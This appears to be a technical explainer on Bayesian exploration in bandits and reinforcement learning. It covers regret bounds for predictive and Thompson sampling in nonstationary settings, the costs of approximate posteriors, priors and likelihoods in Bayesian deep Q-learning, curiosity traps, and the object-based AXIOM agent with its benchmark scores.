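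### What the regret bound guarantees

The regret bound for predictive sampling depends on predictive information. This is the amount that the current rewards of all the arms add to what their past rewards already reveal about the future. Formally, it is the mutual information

$$\Delta_t = I(R_{t+1:\infty};R_t\mid R_{1:t-1}),$$

where $R_t$ lists the rewards of all arms at step $t$. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another. For $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret over $T$ steps is at most

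$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t}.$$

The baseline is an agent that knows all later rewards but not the current ones. This agent does at least as well as one that has seen every arm's past rewards if the rewards have the same statistics forwards and backwards in time, as they do in all of Liu and colleagues' examples.

In a fixed world, the total predictive information is limited, so the regret bound grows with $\sqrt T$, as it does for Thompson sampling. In a changing world, the total usually grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound. Sometimes no policy can avoid this growth, as Liu and colleagues show by constructing a bandit in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to $T$. In the two-coin game, $\Delta_t$ is only about 0.00005 nats, and the bound is less than a cent a step.

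The bound is much weaker when change is slower. In a version of the game where the first coin lands heads 90% of the time, the dealer must swap the second coin on more than 78% of steps for the bound to guarantee that predictive sampling beats choosing at random, and on more than 85% for it to guarantee that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling.

### Simulations

For slower change, the main evidence comes from simulations. Liu and colleagues ran predictive sampling and Thompson sampling for 1,000 steps on pairs of drifting arms with $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.9. Predictive sampling earned more reward than Thompson sampling for every pair, and both methods earned more when information lasted longer.

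They then compared predictive sampling with four other methods: a Thompson sampler that assumed a fixed world, a discounting method, a sliding-window method, and one that restarted periodically. In one test, both arms had a long-run mean of 0.5 and $\gamma=0.85$, so deviations from the mean halved in about four steps. Predictive sampling earned the most reward and explored the least.

In the other test, the first arm had a mean of 0.65 and $\gamma=0.1$, and the second had a mean of 0.55 and $\gamma=0.99$. The second arm was usually worse, but its good periods lasted long enough to exploit. The fixed-world agent gradually stopped pulling it, while the other three methods kept pulling it often, whether or not it was doing well. Predictive sampling pulled it more when it was good and again earned the most. But it had the advantage of knowing each arm's true drift. The other methods for changing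 worlds had only a summary, such as the number of changes, for setting their parameters.

*Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption. Its agent trains several neural networks to predict rewards, and others to predict how the first networks' weights will change. It then estimates each current reward given a predicted future model. On two sets of real recommendation data, one covering a week and the other two months, the agent did significantly better than the leading neural bandit methods, including some designed for changing worlds.

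### How far can Thompson sampling fall behind?

Min and Russo (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, show that Thompson sampling with the right model does well when the best arm changes rarely or predictably. They measure this by the entropy rate $\bar H$ of the best arm, which is the average uncertainty about which arm is best at each step for someone who knows which arms were best before. With $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the long-run regret per step is at most

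$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\,K\,\bar H}.$$

For two arms, the bound is 0.24 if the best arm changes with probability 0.01 per step, and 0.09 if it changes with probability 0.001. Min and Russo show that no algorithm can do much better than Thompson sampling in the worst case. They construct bandits in which every algorithm's regret per step is at least a constant times $\sqrt{K/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the average time between changes of the best arm. Each is a sequence of short fixed bandits that end before any agent could reliably find the best arm.

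The environment can change quickly without adding much regret, as long as the best action rarely changes. Min and Russo simulate a test of two versions of a website, where the visitors' general mood changes quickly but the difference between the versions changes slowly. The better version changed only five times in 1,000 periods, and how fast the mood changed hardly affected regret.

They also analyse a news site with 25 slots for articles, based on Yahoo data in which an article stays up for 17.9 hours on average. By their formulas, a new article arrives about every 43 minutes, but the best article changes only about every 10 hours.

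In the two-coin game, the best coin changes on almost half of all steps. The loss is now measured against a player who can see the second coin and earns 99.5 cents, about 25 more than the Thompson sampler. The bound allows a loss of 83 cents, so it is correct but not very informative.

For worlds that change this fast, Min and Russo propose satisficing, which means aiming for a target that is easier to follow than the best arm at each moment. For example, the target can stay on an arm until that arm falls more than two cents behind the best one. The agent draws a possible history from its posterior, works out which arm the target would be on now, and pulls it. In the two-coin game, the target settles on the first coin within a few steps and stays there, because that coin is never more than a cent behind. Min and Russo bound the regret relative to any such target by the amount of information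 needed to follow it.

### When the change rate is wrong

So far the agent has known how fast its world changes. Now suppose a Thompson sampler assumes the wrong change rate for the earlier two-context arm. That arm gives a reward 90% of the time in the good context and 10% of the time in the bad one, and its true probability of switching contexts is 0.01 per step. A second arm gives a reward with a constant probability of 50%.

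First, suppose the agent assumes a rate of one in a million. When the good context ends, the agent needs seven failures in a row to conclude that the context is probably bad, instead of the three it would need with the right rate. The four extra failures are a small loss.

Recovery is much slower once the agent has left the arm, because it gets no more evidence about the arm and only the assumed change rate can lead it to try the arm again. An agent that was certain the context was bad would return after about 13 steps on average if it assumes the right rate, but after about 1,250 if it assumes the wrong one. By then the context will have switched about a dozen times.

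Suppose the agent assumes a rate of 0.2. Before each pull, it gives the bad context a probability of at least 20%, however many successes it has just seen. It therefore chooses the other arm at least 20% of the time, which lowers its expected reward by at least 0.08 per step while the context is good. A single failure raises the probability of the bad context to about 70%, although 10% of pulls fail in the good context too.

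The same errors occur with gradual drift. Min and Russo show that exact Bayesian updating then works much like a moving average that gives recent rewards more weight, and the assumed drift determines how quickly old rewards lose influence. The table gives the long-run errors for an arm that the agent observes at every step, with a noise level of 1. Drift is the standard deviation of the per-step change in the arm's mean.

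| True drift | Assumed drift | Typical error | Error the agent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

An agent that assumes too little drift makes errors seven times as large as it expects, so it explores too little to discover them. If it assumes too much drift, its estimates are about twice as noisy as they need to be, and it explores to resolve uncertainty that the correct assumption would have avoided.

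### Learning the change rate

An agent that doesn't know the change rate can put a prior on it. Suppose it thinks rates of 0.001 and 0.01 per step are equally likely and that it can see each change. After 100 steps without a change, the lower rate has a probability of 71%. If a change then occurs, the odds shift by a factor of ten toward the higher rate, which now has a probability of 80%. When changes are hidden, the agent has to average over when they might have happened. Liu and colleagues assume known rates in their own analysis, but point to methods for this by Turner, Saatci and Rasmussen (2009) and by Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2010).

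Learning the rate of change takes time because changes are rare. At a rate of 0.01 per step, an agent sees about ten changes in 1,000 steps, which is enough to estimate the rate only to within about a third. In a bandit it may see fewer, because an agent that starts by assuming too low a rate seldom returns to the arms it has left. Data from earlier problems can help. Min and Russo suggest that a company with thousands of past website tests could use them to estimate how quickly the differences between versions change.

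### Changes of a kind the agent never considered

No change rate is right if the world doesn't change the way the agent assumes. Suppose an arm's context switches exactly every ten steps, but the agent considers only random switches. With enough data it can learn that switches happen on a tenth of steps, but it can't learn when the next one is due. Each switch surprises it, so its regret per step never falls to zero. If its hypotheses included the cycle, it could learn the timing and prepare for each switch. Min and Russo's bound reflects this, because the entropy rate of a regular cycle is zero no matter how often the best arm changes.

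*Non-Stationary Latent Auto-Regressive Bandits* (Trella, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where the designers don't know what causes the change. The motivating example is health apps, whose users become more or less engaged for reasons nobody has modelled. In the paper's model, the rewards of all the arms depend on a hidden quantity, which depends on its own last $k$ values plus noise. The paper shows how to predict the next reward from the last $k$ rewards and the arms that produced them. The coefficients in this prediction stay fixed, so an agent can learn them as it would in a fixed world.

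Their algorithm is optimistic, not Bayesian. If it is given $k$, its regret grows no faster than $k\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, measured against an agent that is given the coefficients and past noise but can't observe the hidden quantity. In simulations, it beat a standard optimistic method even with the wrong $k$. That method assumes a fixed world, though, so the comparison doesn't show how the algorithm would do against a method that discards old data. The algorithm also requires the rewards to depend linearly on the hidden quantity.

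## What does it cost to compute the posterior only approximately?

Most of the agents so far could apply Bayes' rule exactly, because their beliefs were counts, bell curves or probabilities over a short list. An agent that learns to play a video game usually stores what it knows in a neural network, whose outputs depend on thousands of numbers called weights. Its hypotheses are the possible settings of those weights. It can multiply the prior by the likelihood for any one setting, but to turn the result into a probability it also needs the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the sum of these products over all settings. One layer that connects 128 units to 128 others has 16,384 weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the sum would have about $10^{4932}$ terms.

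Thompson sampling needs only one draw from the posterior at a time, but even one exact draw is usually intractable, so the agent draws from an approximate posterior.

### Stand-ins for the posterior

Variational inference starts from a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts the parameters to make a distribution $Q$ in that family as close as possible to the posterior $\Pi$. It usually minimises $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, because the unknown denominator only adds a constant to this divergence, so it doesn't affect which $Q$ is best. The popular mean-field version treats all the unknown quantities as independent. If the posterior is a bell curve, each quantity keeps only the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew all the others. For two mean rewards with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, mean-field inference gives standard deviations of 0.44.

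Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possible settings, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. In the Langevin version, each step moves the weights towards higher posterior density and adds random noise. MCMC doesn't require computing the denominator, but its samples are exact only in the limit, and every new observation changes the distribution it should be sampling from.

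An ensemble is a set of models that differ in their random starting points or in random changes to their training data. The agent picks one at random and acts on it, as if it were a draw from the posterior. This takes little compute and often works well. But according to *Bayesian Ensembles for Exploration in Deep Q-Learning* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan), there is no theoretical reason for one common type of ensemble to resemble the true posterior.

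Proofs about Thompson sampling rely on exact draws from the posterior. If the prior is right, the sampled environment and the true one have the same distribution given the agent's data, so the best reward in the sampled environment equals the best reward in the true one on average. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) points out that one part of the regret therefore vanishes on average. With an approximate posterior, that part may not vanish, so a proof has to bound it separately.

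### Measuring the error

One might hope that a small error in the posterior costs only a little reward. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, showed that even a small constant error can make regret grow in proportion to time. They measure the error by the alpha-divergence,

$$D_\alpha(\Pi,Q)=\frac{1-\int \pi(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx}{\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

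where $\pi$ and $q$ are the densities of the exact and approximate posteriors. The number $\alpha$ determines which mistakes count most. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$, which is large if $Q$ neglects something that the posterior considers likely. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, it becomes $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, which is large if $Q$ gives substantial probability to something that the posterior almost rules out. Minimising the divergence with a large $\alpha$ therefore tends to give a wide approximation that covers the whole posterior, and a small $\alpha$ tends to give a narrow one that fits the main peak. Variational inference normally uses $\alpha=0$, and a method called expectation propagation uses $\alpha=1$.

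Suppose the posterior gives arm 1 a 99% chance of being the better of two arms, while the approximation gives it 90%. Then $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ is 0.07 and $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is 0.14. If more data raise the posterior probability to 99.9999% while the approximation stays at 90%, the first divergence rises only to 0.11 and the second rises to 1.06. As the posterior becomes even more certain, the first stays at about 0.11 while the second keeps growing.

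### Too wide and too narrow

Even with a limit on $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$, an agent can therefore pull the worse arm 10% of the time forever. Phan and colleagues construct such an approximation by moving a fixed share of the probability from environments where arm 1 is better to environments where arm 2 is. With an error of $\epsilon$ at $\alpha=1$, the agent can pull the worse arm with probability at least $1-e^{-\epsilon}$ at every step. If the arms' mean rewards differ by 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.105, the agent loses about 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps. More data can't help, because the exact posterior already identifies the better arm and the agent doesn't act on that posterior. A similar construction works for every $\alpha$ above 0. Even if the agent uses this approximation on only a tenth of the steps, its regret grows in proportion to time.

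An approximate posterior that is too narrow harms the agent by stopping it from collecting data. Suppose a clinic has a standard treatment and a new one that is better, but the agent is 90% sure that the standard one is better. The agent also believes that the difference between the treatments is unrelated to how well the standard one works, so results from the standard treatment can't change the 90%.

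An approximation $Q$ could keep only the part of the posterior $\Pi$ in which the standard treatment is better. That part holds 90% of the probability, so the error $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ is $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105. An agent using this approximation chooses the standard treatment for every patient. It keeps learning about that treatment, but the 90% doesn't change, so the error stays at 0.105. An exact Thompson sampler would give the new treatment to one patient in ten at first and find out that it is better. Phan and colleagues prove that an approximate agent can fail like this for every $\alpha$ below 1. For values between 0 and 1, an agent can therefore fail in either way.

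The theorems show what can happen when the approximation error is small, but they don't establish that any particular method behaves this way. Both approximations are artificial, and the second also requires a prior under which pulling the favoured arm reveals nothing about how the arms compare.

### One hundred pulls of two arms

Phan and colleagues also ran a simulation with less contrived errors. Arm 1 had a mean reward of 0.6 and arm 2 had 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The prior favoured the wrong arm, with means of 0.1 for arm 1 and 0.9 for arm 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. One agent sampled from the exact posterior, and two used approximations. The wide sampler multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5, for a $D(\Pi\,\|\,Q)$ of about 2, and the narrow sampler by 0.3, for a $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$ of about 1.5. Each agent had 1,000 runs of 100 steps, and both approximations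 led to more regret than exact sampling.

The table shows the probability that each agent pulls arm 1, the better arm, if the average rewards it has seen match the true means.

| Sampler | First pull | Arm 2 well known, arm 1 untried | After 50 pulls of each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13% | 21% | 99% |
| Wide | 40% | 43% | 71% |
| Narrow | 0.01% | 0.4% | 100% |

The wide sampler tries arm 1 early but is slow to settle on it. The narrow sampler would settle on it immediately if it had the data, but it has less than a one in three chance of trying arm 1 at all in 100 steps.

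To check this explanation, Phan and colleagues had the approximate and exact samplers use each other's data. The wide sampler did no better with an exact sampler's data, and an exact sampler did as well as usual with the wide sampler's data, so the wide sampler was collecting good data but choosing badly. The narrow sampler improved a lot with an exact sampler's data, while an exact sampler using the narrow sampler's data did little better than the narrow sampler itself.

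These errors are milder than the ones in the theorems. The wide sampler eventually learns, because its standard deviations still shrink as data come in. But they take about 1,000 pulls of each arm to become as small as the exact sampler's are after 50.

### When a little forced exploration is enough

If the agent lacks data, the simplest fix is to make it collect some. In the same simulation, Phan and colleagues had the agents pull a random arm with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, which is only about five random pulls in 100 steps. These pulls lowered the narrow sampler's regret but did not help the wide sampler, which already had enough data.

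They prove that this repair works for all $\alpha\le 0$, under standard assumptions about the prior and the rewards. The probability of a random pull must fall to zero, but slowly enough that the expected number of random pulls grows without limit. A probability of $1/t$ at step $t$ meets both conditions and gives about ten random pulls in the first 10,000 steps. Regret then grows more slowly than time, however large the constant error is. The random pulls make the exact posterior concentrate on the best arm, and the limit on the divergence forces the approximation to follow. But this can take a long time. With a limit of 1.06 on $D(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$, the approximation may still give the wrong arm a 10% probability when the exact posterior gives it almost one in a million.

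Forced exploration also lowered the regret of two practical methods, mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of five models, in a test with 50 arms and 3,000 steps. The forced exploration consisted of about 250 random pulls, or five per arm.

A larger ensemble is another option, but the theoretical guarantee requires a very large one. Phan and colleagues restate this guarantee, which Lu and Van Roy published in 2017. With two arms and 10,000 steps, it requires about 7,900 models to limit the ensemble's extra regret over exact Thompson sampling to 11% of the gap between the arms per step. The bound on total extra regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps.

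### Limiting both kinds of error

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, found a condition that makes forced exploration unnecessary. They study bandits in which each arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Their condition is that two alpha-divergences between the posterior and its approximation, one with $\alpha$ above 1 and the other with $\alpha$ below 0, stay below some finite limit at every step, though the limit doesn't have to be small. The first keeps the approximation from giving too little probability to weights that are plausible under the posterior, and the second keeps it from giving much probability to weights that are extremely unlikely under the posterior.

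Under this condition, the upper bound on regret still grows as $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, as it does with exact sampling, but its constants are larger. The main constant depends on the probability that a draw is optimistic by at least one standard deviation, which is 0.16 for a bell curve. With $\alpha=2$ and an error of 1, the theorem guarantees a probability of only 0.008, which makes that part of the bound 19 times as large. The bound is loose, because the formula gives 0.025 instead of 0.16 even when the error is zero.

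Multiplying the width of a bell curve by a constant satisfies both limits for values of $\alpha$ close enough to 1 and 0. Errors like those in the two-arm simulation therefore affect the agent's regret, but not how fast the bound on it grows. Huang and colleagues show that regret can again grow in proportion to time if the only limit is on one divergence with $\alpha$ above 0.

They also tested an approximation that saves computing time by ignoring correlations when it inverts a matrix. With ten arms, 5 to 20 features and up to 1,000 steps, its regret was similar to that of exact sampling, but they averaged only ten runs of each test.

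The exact posterior in this theorem is already wider than the one Bayes' rule gives. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues, 2026) explains why theorists widen it. As the number of features, $d$, grows, an optimistic draw becomes less likely, and without widening, the paper's bound on regret grows exponentially with $d$. Raising the likelihood to the power $1/d$ prevents this. With 20 features, each observation then counts as a twentieth of one, and once the data outweigh the prior, the standard deviations are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. Phan and colleagues happened to use the same factor for their wide sampler. Extra width protects against the worst case in problems with many features, but it wastes pulls when there are only two arms.

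With some MCMC methods, the error shrinks as data accumulate instead of staying constant. According to Huang and colleagues, Mazumdar and colleagues showed in 2020 that a Langevin sampler of this kind achieves the optimal rate of regret in ordinary bandits. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) lists competitive bounds for several other samplers, including some variational ones. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) notes that approximate samplers generally have no guarantees in reinforcement learning with many states, and offers one for Langevin sampling under which regret grows more slowly than time.

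### Sharpening the posterior of a neural network

None of these results covers deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. After every step, the agent compares its estimate with the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference, called the temporal-difference error. A Bayesian version needs a prior for the weights and a likelihood for the errors, and researchers usually choose bell curves for both.

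van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested how good the resulting posterior is. Their agent ran ten MCMC chains in parallel, each producing sampled networks, and followed one sampled network for several steps before switching to another. They then sharpened the posterior by raising it to a power,

$$p_\tau(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;\big(p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big)^{1/\tau},$$

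where $\tau$ is called the temperature. At $\tau=1$ this is Bayes' rule. At $\tau=0.1$ a bell curve's standard deviation is smaller by a factor of 3.2, and at $\tau=0$ each chain simply looks for the most probable weights. If the prior and likelihood were right and the sampler accurate, one would expect $\tau=1$ to work best.

It didn't in either of two tests. The first used four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with 50 runs per setting. Lower temperatures gave higher scores, even on Breakout, the game for which the researchers had tuned the agent at $\tau=1$. The second used Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent must move right at every step to reach the reward. After 200,000 episodes, with 40 runs per setting, the agent at $\tau=0$ again did better. Wenzel and colleagues had found the same pattern, known as the cold posterior effect, in image classifiers and similar networks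 in 2020.

The Deep Sea result is more surprising, because an agent whose posterior is too narrow should explore too little. But the agent at $\tau=0$ still had ten networks, which presumably differed enough to give it some variety in what it tried.

The effect is weaker evidence against Bayes' rule than it looks. When the prior and the likelihood are both Gaussian, setting $\tau=0.1$ gives the same posterior as keeping $\tau=1$ and dividing both assumed standard deviations by 3.2. For the MinAtar agent, that would mean lowering the standard deviation of the errors from 0.56 to 0.18 and that of the weights from 1.68 to 0.53. The search that picked 0.56 and 1.68 also allowed these smaller values. Either the search missed a better setting for Breakout in its 90 trials, or part of the gain comes from how the sampler behaves at low temperatures.

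### Testing the prior

To see what a realistic prior would look like, van der Vaart and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learning agents on 18 tasks and looked at the weights in the middle layer of the agents' networks. Large weights were much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as $e^{-|w|/b}$, fit much better.

A bell curve and a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation differ greatly in the tails. In a layer of 16,384 weights, we would expect about one weight to be more than four standard deviations from zero under the bell curve, and about 57 under the Laplace distribution. The bell curve is a wrongly weighted prior because it allows every setting of the weights but gives some realistic ones far too little probability.

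Replacing the bell curve with a Laplace distribution takes one line of code. In 30 runs on each MinAtar game, this significantly improved the agent at $\tau=1$, even though van der Vaart and colleagues had tuned its other settings for the bell curve. They also fitted a more flexible prior, with 11 parameters per layer, to the weights of agents trained on tasks other than the MinAtar games. This prior did better still and almost closed the gap between $\tau=1$ and $\tau=0$ on Space Invaders, Freeway and Asterix, but not on Breakout. Changing the prior had little effect at $\tau=0$. The paper shows the gains as learning curves, without a table of scores.

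These results suggest that the prior causes much of the cold posterior effect. They don't show that the learned prior is the right one, because the weights at the end of training also depend on the training method. The learned prior also treats the weights as independent.

### Why a better sampler can't fix the likelihood

The likelihood was wrong as well. Van der Vaart and colleagues collected 8,192 temporal-difference errors from trained agents and tested whether they could have come from any normal distribution or any logistic distribution, which has heavier tails. The tests rejected both on every task. The fits were far from perfect, and in the worst cases the observed and assumed cumulative probabilities differed by more than 0.4. The size of the mismatch matters because, with so many errors, a test can reject even a nearly perfect fit.

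Most of these tasks don't fit the usual argument for a bell curve, which is that the value of an action is a sum of many rewards and such sums tend to follow one. In these tasks, episodes end and many rewards are zero. The values of successive states also depend on largely the same future rewards, so they aren't independent. In a game without chance events, an agent that had learned the exact values and always took the best action would make no errors. The shapes also varied a lot from task to task, so a single likelihood probably won't suit them all.

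A sampler draws from the posterior defined by the prior and likelihood, so if the likelihood is wrong, even a perfect sampler draws from the wrong distribution. That distribution may have the wrong width, which leads to too much or too little exploration, and it may also have the wrong centre. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. With a Gaussian likelihood, the posterior for the typical reward concentrates on the mean, which is 1, but with a Laplace likelihood it concentrates on the median, which is 0, so the agent would treat the action as worthless. Running longer chains or collecting more data would not correct this.

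A more accurate likelihood can also make learning harder. Van der Vaart and colleagues fitted a likelihood for each game to the errors of an agent that had already mastered it, which is impossible for an agent new to the game. They ran each setting ten times with the learned prior. The agent at $\tau=1$ now beat the one at $\tau=0$ on three games, and neither learned anything on Asterix. But both did much worse than with the bell-curve likelihood. On Breakout, they scored at most about 10, while the best of the earlier agents reached about 80, according to plots in van der Vaart (2026), *Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments.

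The fitted likelihoods have a sharp peak because a trained agent makes mostly small errors. An untrained agent makes large errors, which can cause very large changes to the weights under such a likelihood. Van der Vaart and colleagues conclude that an accurate likelihood removes the cold posterior effect. The result is weak support for this conclusion, since the agent at $\tau=0$ may have performed worse only because the unstable training affected it more.

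### Why sharpen here and flatten there?

In the misspecified regressions of Grünwald and van Ommen, SafeBayes improved predictions by flattening the likelihood, so that each observation counted as less than one. The opposite change helped in deep Q-learning, where an observation counts as ten at $\tau=0.1$.

Whether sharpening or flattening the likelihood helps depends on how the likelihood misjudges the evidence. If the real errors have a standard deviation of 0.18 but the agent assumes 0.56, each observation contains about ten times as much information as the agent's likelihood implies, and sharpening it corrects the mistake. This could easily happen in games where chance plays a small part. In the regressions, the agent treated the noise-free points as strong evidence for needlessly complicated hypotheses, and flattening the likelihood helped by giving those points less weight.

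SafeBayes weakens the likelihood but leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior has more influence on the posterior. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens both, which also helps if the prior on the weights is too wide.

Sharpening may help for another reason. A Thompson sampler acts on a single draw from the posterior, and if the posterior is too wide, small random errors in thousands of weights can add up to a network that plays badly. This would resemble the wide sampler in the two-arm simulation, which kept pulling the worse arm even after it had enough data to identify the better one. These explanations fit the results, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. Jaiswal and colleagues flatten the posterior for a different reason. Their model is well-specified, and they widen the posterior only to make sure the agent explores.

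### Is approximate Bayesian inference worth the trouble?

Phan and colleagues left open whether an agent that can't compute its posterior should use an approximate one or switch to a method that needs no posterior. For deep Q-learning and similar methods, van der Vaart concludes in the thesis that Bayesian agents rarely do better than non-Bayesian ones. For example, ensembles trained by a Bayesian sampling method beat basic ensembles on several tasks, but on some others they lost to ensembles that use simpler tricks to keep their models different.

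*Conservative Value Priors* (Valdettaro, Li and Faisal, 2026) reports an exception, a Bayesian method that outperformed comparable methods on standard tests of simulated movement. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, so it doesn't have to explore, and its prior on values is deliberately cautious.

Van der Vaart suggests that Bayesian methods may work better for agents that learn a model of the environment. A likelihood for temporal-difference errors depends on the rewards, the transitions and the agent's own changing policy. When an agent learns a model, the transition probabilities provide the likelihood, and a designer can more easily judge whether the prior makes sense.

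## Where can a good prior come from when the inputs are images and movements?

A prior over models of the environment is easy to write down when the agent can count how often each transition happens. A grid of 100 cells with four actions has 100 × 4 × 100, or 40,000, transition probabilities. An agent with a pseudo-count for each can learn them because it keeps returning to the same cells. An agent with a camera can't learn this way, because it hardly ever sees the same image twice. There are $2^{4096}$, or about $10^{1233}$, possible black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a robot that took 30 pictures a second for a century would collect only about $10^{11}$. With independent Dirichlet rows, nearly every row it looked up would still hold its initial pseudo-counts.

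The agent has to apply what it learns from one picture to others, and the prior determines which others. In the grid, data from a cell eventually correct a bad prior for that cell. With images there is never enough data on any one state, so a wrong assumption about which pictures are alike affects predictions everywhere. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) compared two ensembles of neural networks that were identical except that one added a fixed random network to each member, as a kind of prior. The more dimensions the input had, the larger the training sets on which this addition still gave a clear advantage.

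### Noise that attracts curious agents

Images also contain a lot that is unpredictable and has nothing to do with reward. The television that changes channels at random began as a thought experiment, and *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested it. The agents got a bonus for observations they had failed to predict, and their maze contained a television whose channel they could change. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Burda and colleagues warn that even a regular world can cause this problem if a poor model or a partial view makes it look unpredictable.

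In a similar test, *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that an agent with a popular novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in the television's room as an agent trained only to reach a goal. The television lowered the first agent's success rate by only about 11% and the second's by about 8%.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the problem to confusing epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that more data cannot remove. A Bayesian agent can distinguish the two. Suppose the television shows one of 16 channels at random. The average surprise at each new channel stays at 2.77 nats. But after $n$ observations, the next one provides only about $15/(2n)$ nats of information about the channel probabilities, which is 0.0075 nats after 1,000 observations.

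This protection depends on the prior. Suppose the screen shows random dots, and the agent's model has a separate unknown rate for each of the 4,096 pixels. After 1,000 frames, the next frame still provides about 2 nats of information about those rates. Finding out which of two cells holds the frisbee on the frozen lake provides at most 0.69 nats. An agent that values information for its own sake would therefore prefer the screen for about 3,000 frames. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the curse of curiosity, in which an agent may spend its whole life collecting irrelevant facts.

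A Bayes-optimal agent doesn't get stuck watching the television, because it values information only for the reward it can bring. Lidayan and colleagues show how to change a curiosity bonus to avoid the same problem. The designer rewards the agent when its prediction error rises and penalizes it when the error falls, rather than rewarding the error at every step. The agent gains reward by turning towards the television and loses it by turning away, so it can't accumulate reward by watching.

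### A prior made of objects

One way to supply structure is to design it by hand. *AXIOM* (Heins et al., 2025) presents an agent for simple video games. The agent's prior assumes that the screen shows a small number of objects, which move in simple ways and seldom affect each other. The agent consists of four mixture models, each representing its data as coming from a set of clusters, and uses no neural networks.

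- **Pixels to objects.** The first model treats each of the 33,600 pixels as a point with a colour and a position, and explains the points with up to 32 bell curves called slots. A slot records an object's position, colour, width and height.
- **Object types.** The second model sorts the slots into up to 32 types by colour and shape. What the agent learns from one falling rock then applies to every rock.
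- **Motion patterns.** The third model has up to 500 linear rules of the form $x_t = D\,x_{t-1} + b$, where $x_t$ describes an object at step $t$. One rule might describe a ball in free flight and another a paddle moving left. All objects share the same rules.
- **Interactions.** The fourth model has up to 5,000 clusters of situations. Each cluster combines an object's type and position, the nearest object and its distance, the agent's action, the reward, and the motion pattern that applies next. A cluster for "ball touching paddle" lets the agent predict that the ball will stop falling and bounce.

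A colour frame contains about 100,000 numbers. Seven numbers for each of 32 slots make 224.

The agent starts with almost no clusters and adds them as it plays. For each new observation, it finds the existing cluster that predicts the observation best. If that cluster gives the observation less than a set fraction of the probability density that an empty cluster would, the agent creates a new one. The fraction is one in ten for motion patterns and interactions but one in ten thousand for object types, so the existing clusters must fit much worse before the agent adds a new object type.

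Every 500 frames, the agent also tries to merge interaction clusters. Suppose it has lost three points, each when the ball reached a different place along the bottom of the screen. Merging the three clusters produces the general rule that the ball reaching the bottom is bad, even at places where it has never landed.

After each frame, the agent updates an approximate posterior by mean-field variational inference. To choose an action, it simulates up to 512 action sequences and compares their expected free energy, the objective from active inference. It seeks information about the interaction clusters, not individual pixels, so it should be less drawn to a screen full of random dots, though none of the games tests this.

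### Scores after 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues also designed the ten test games, which resemble classics such as Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The player gains a point for each success and loses one for each failure. They compared AXIOM with two deep reinforcement learning agents known for learning from little data. BBF learns values directly, and DreamerV3 trains a neural network to model the world. The table gives total scores after 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, and includes two versions of AXIOM, each with one part removed.

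| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
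| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

AXIOM outscored both rivals on six games and was level with the better one on two. Heins and colleagues write that it did at least as well as both on every game, but in their own results it scored lower than both on Cross and Drive. Its lead on Impact is small compared with the variation between runs.

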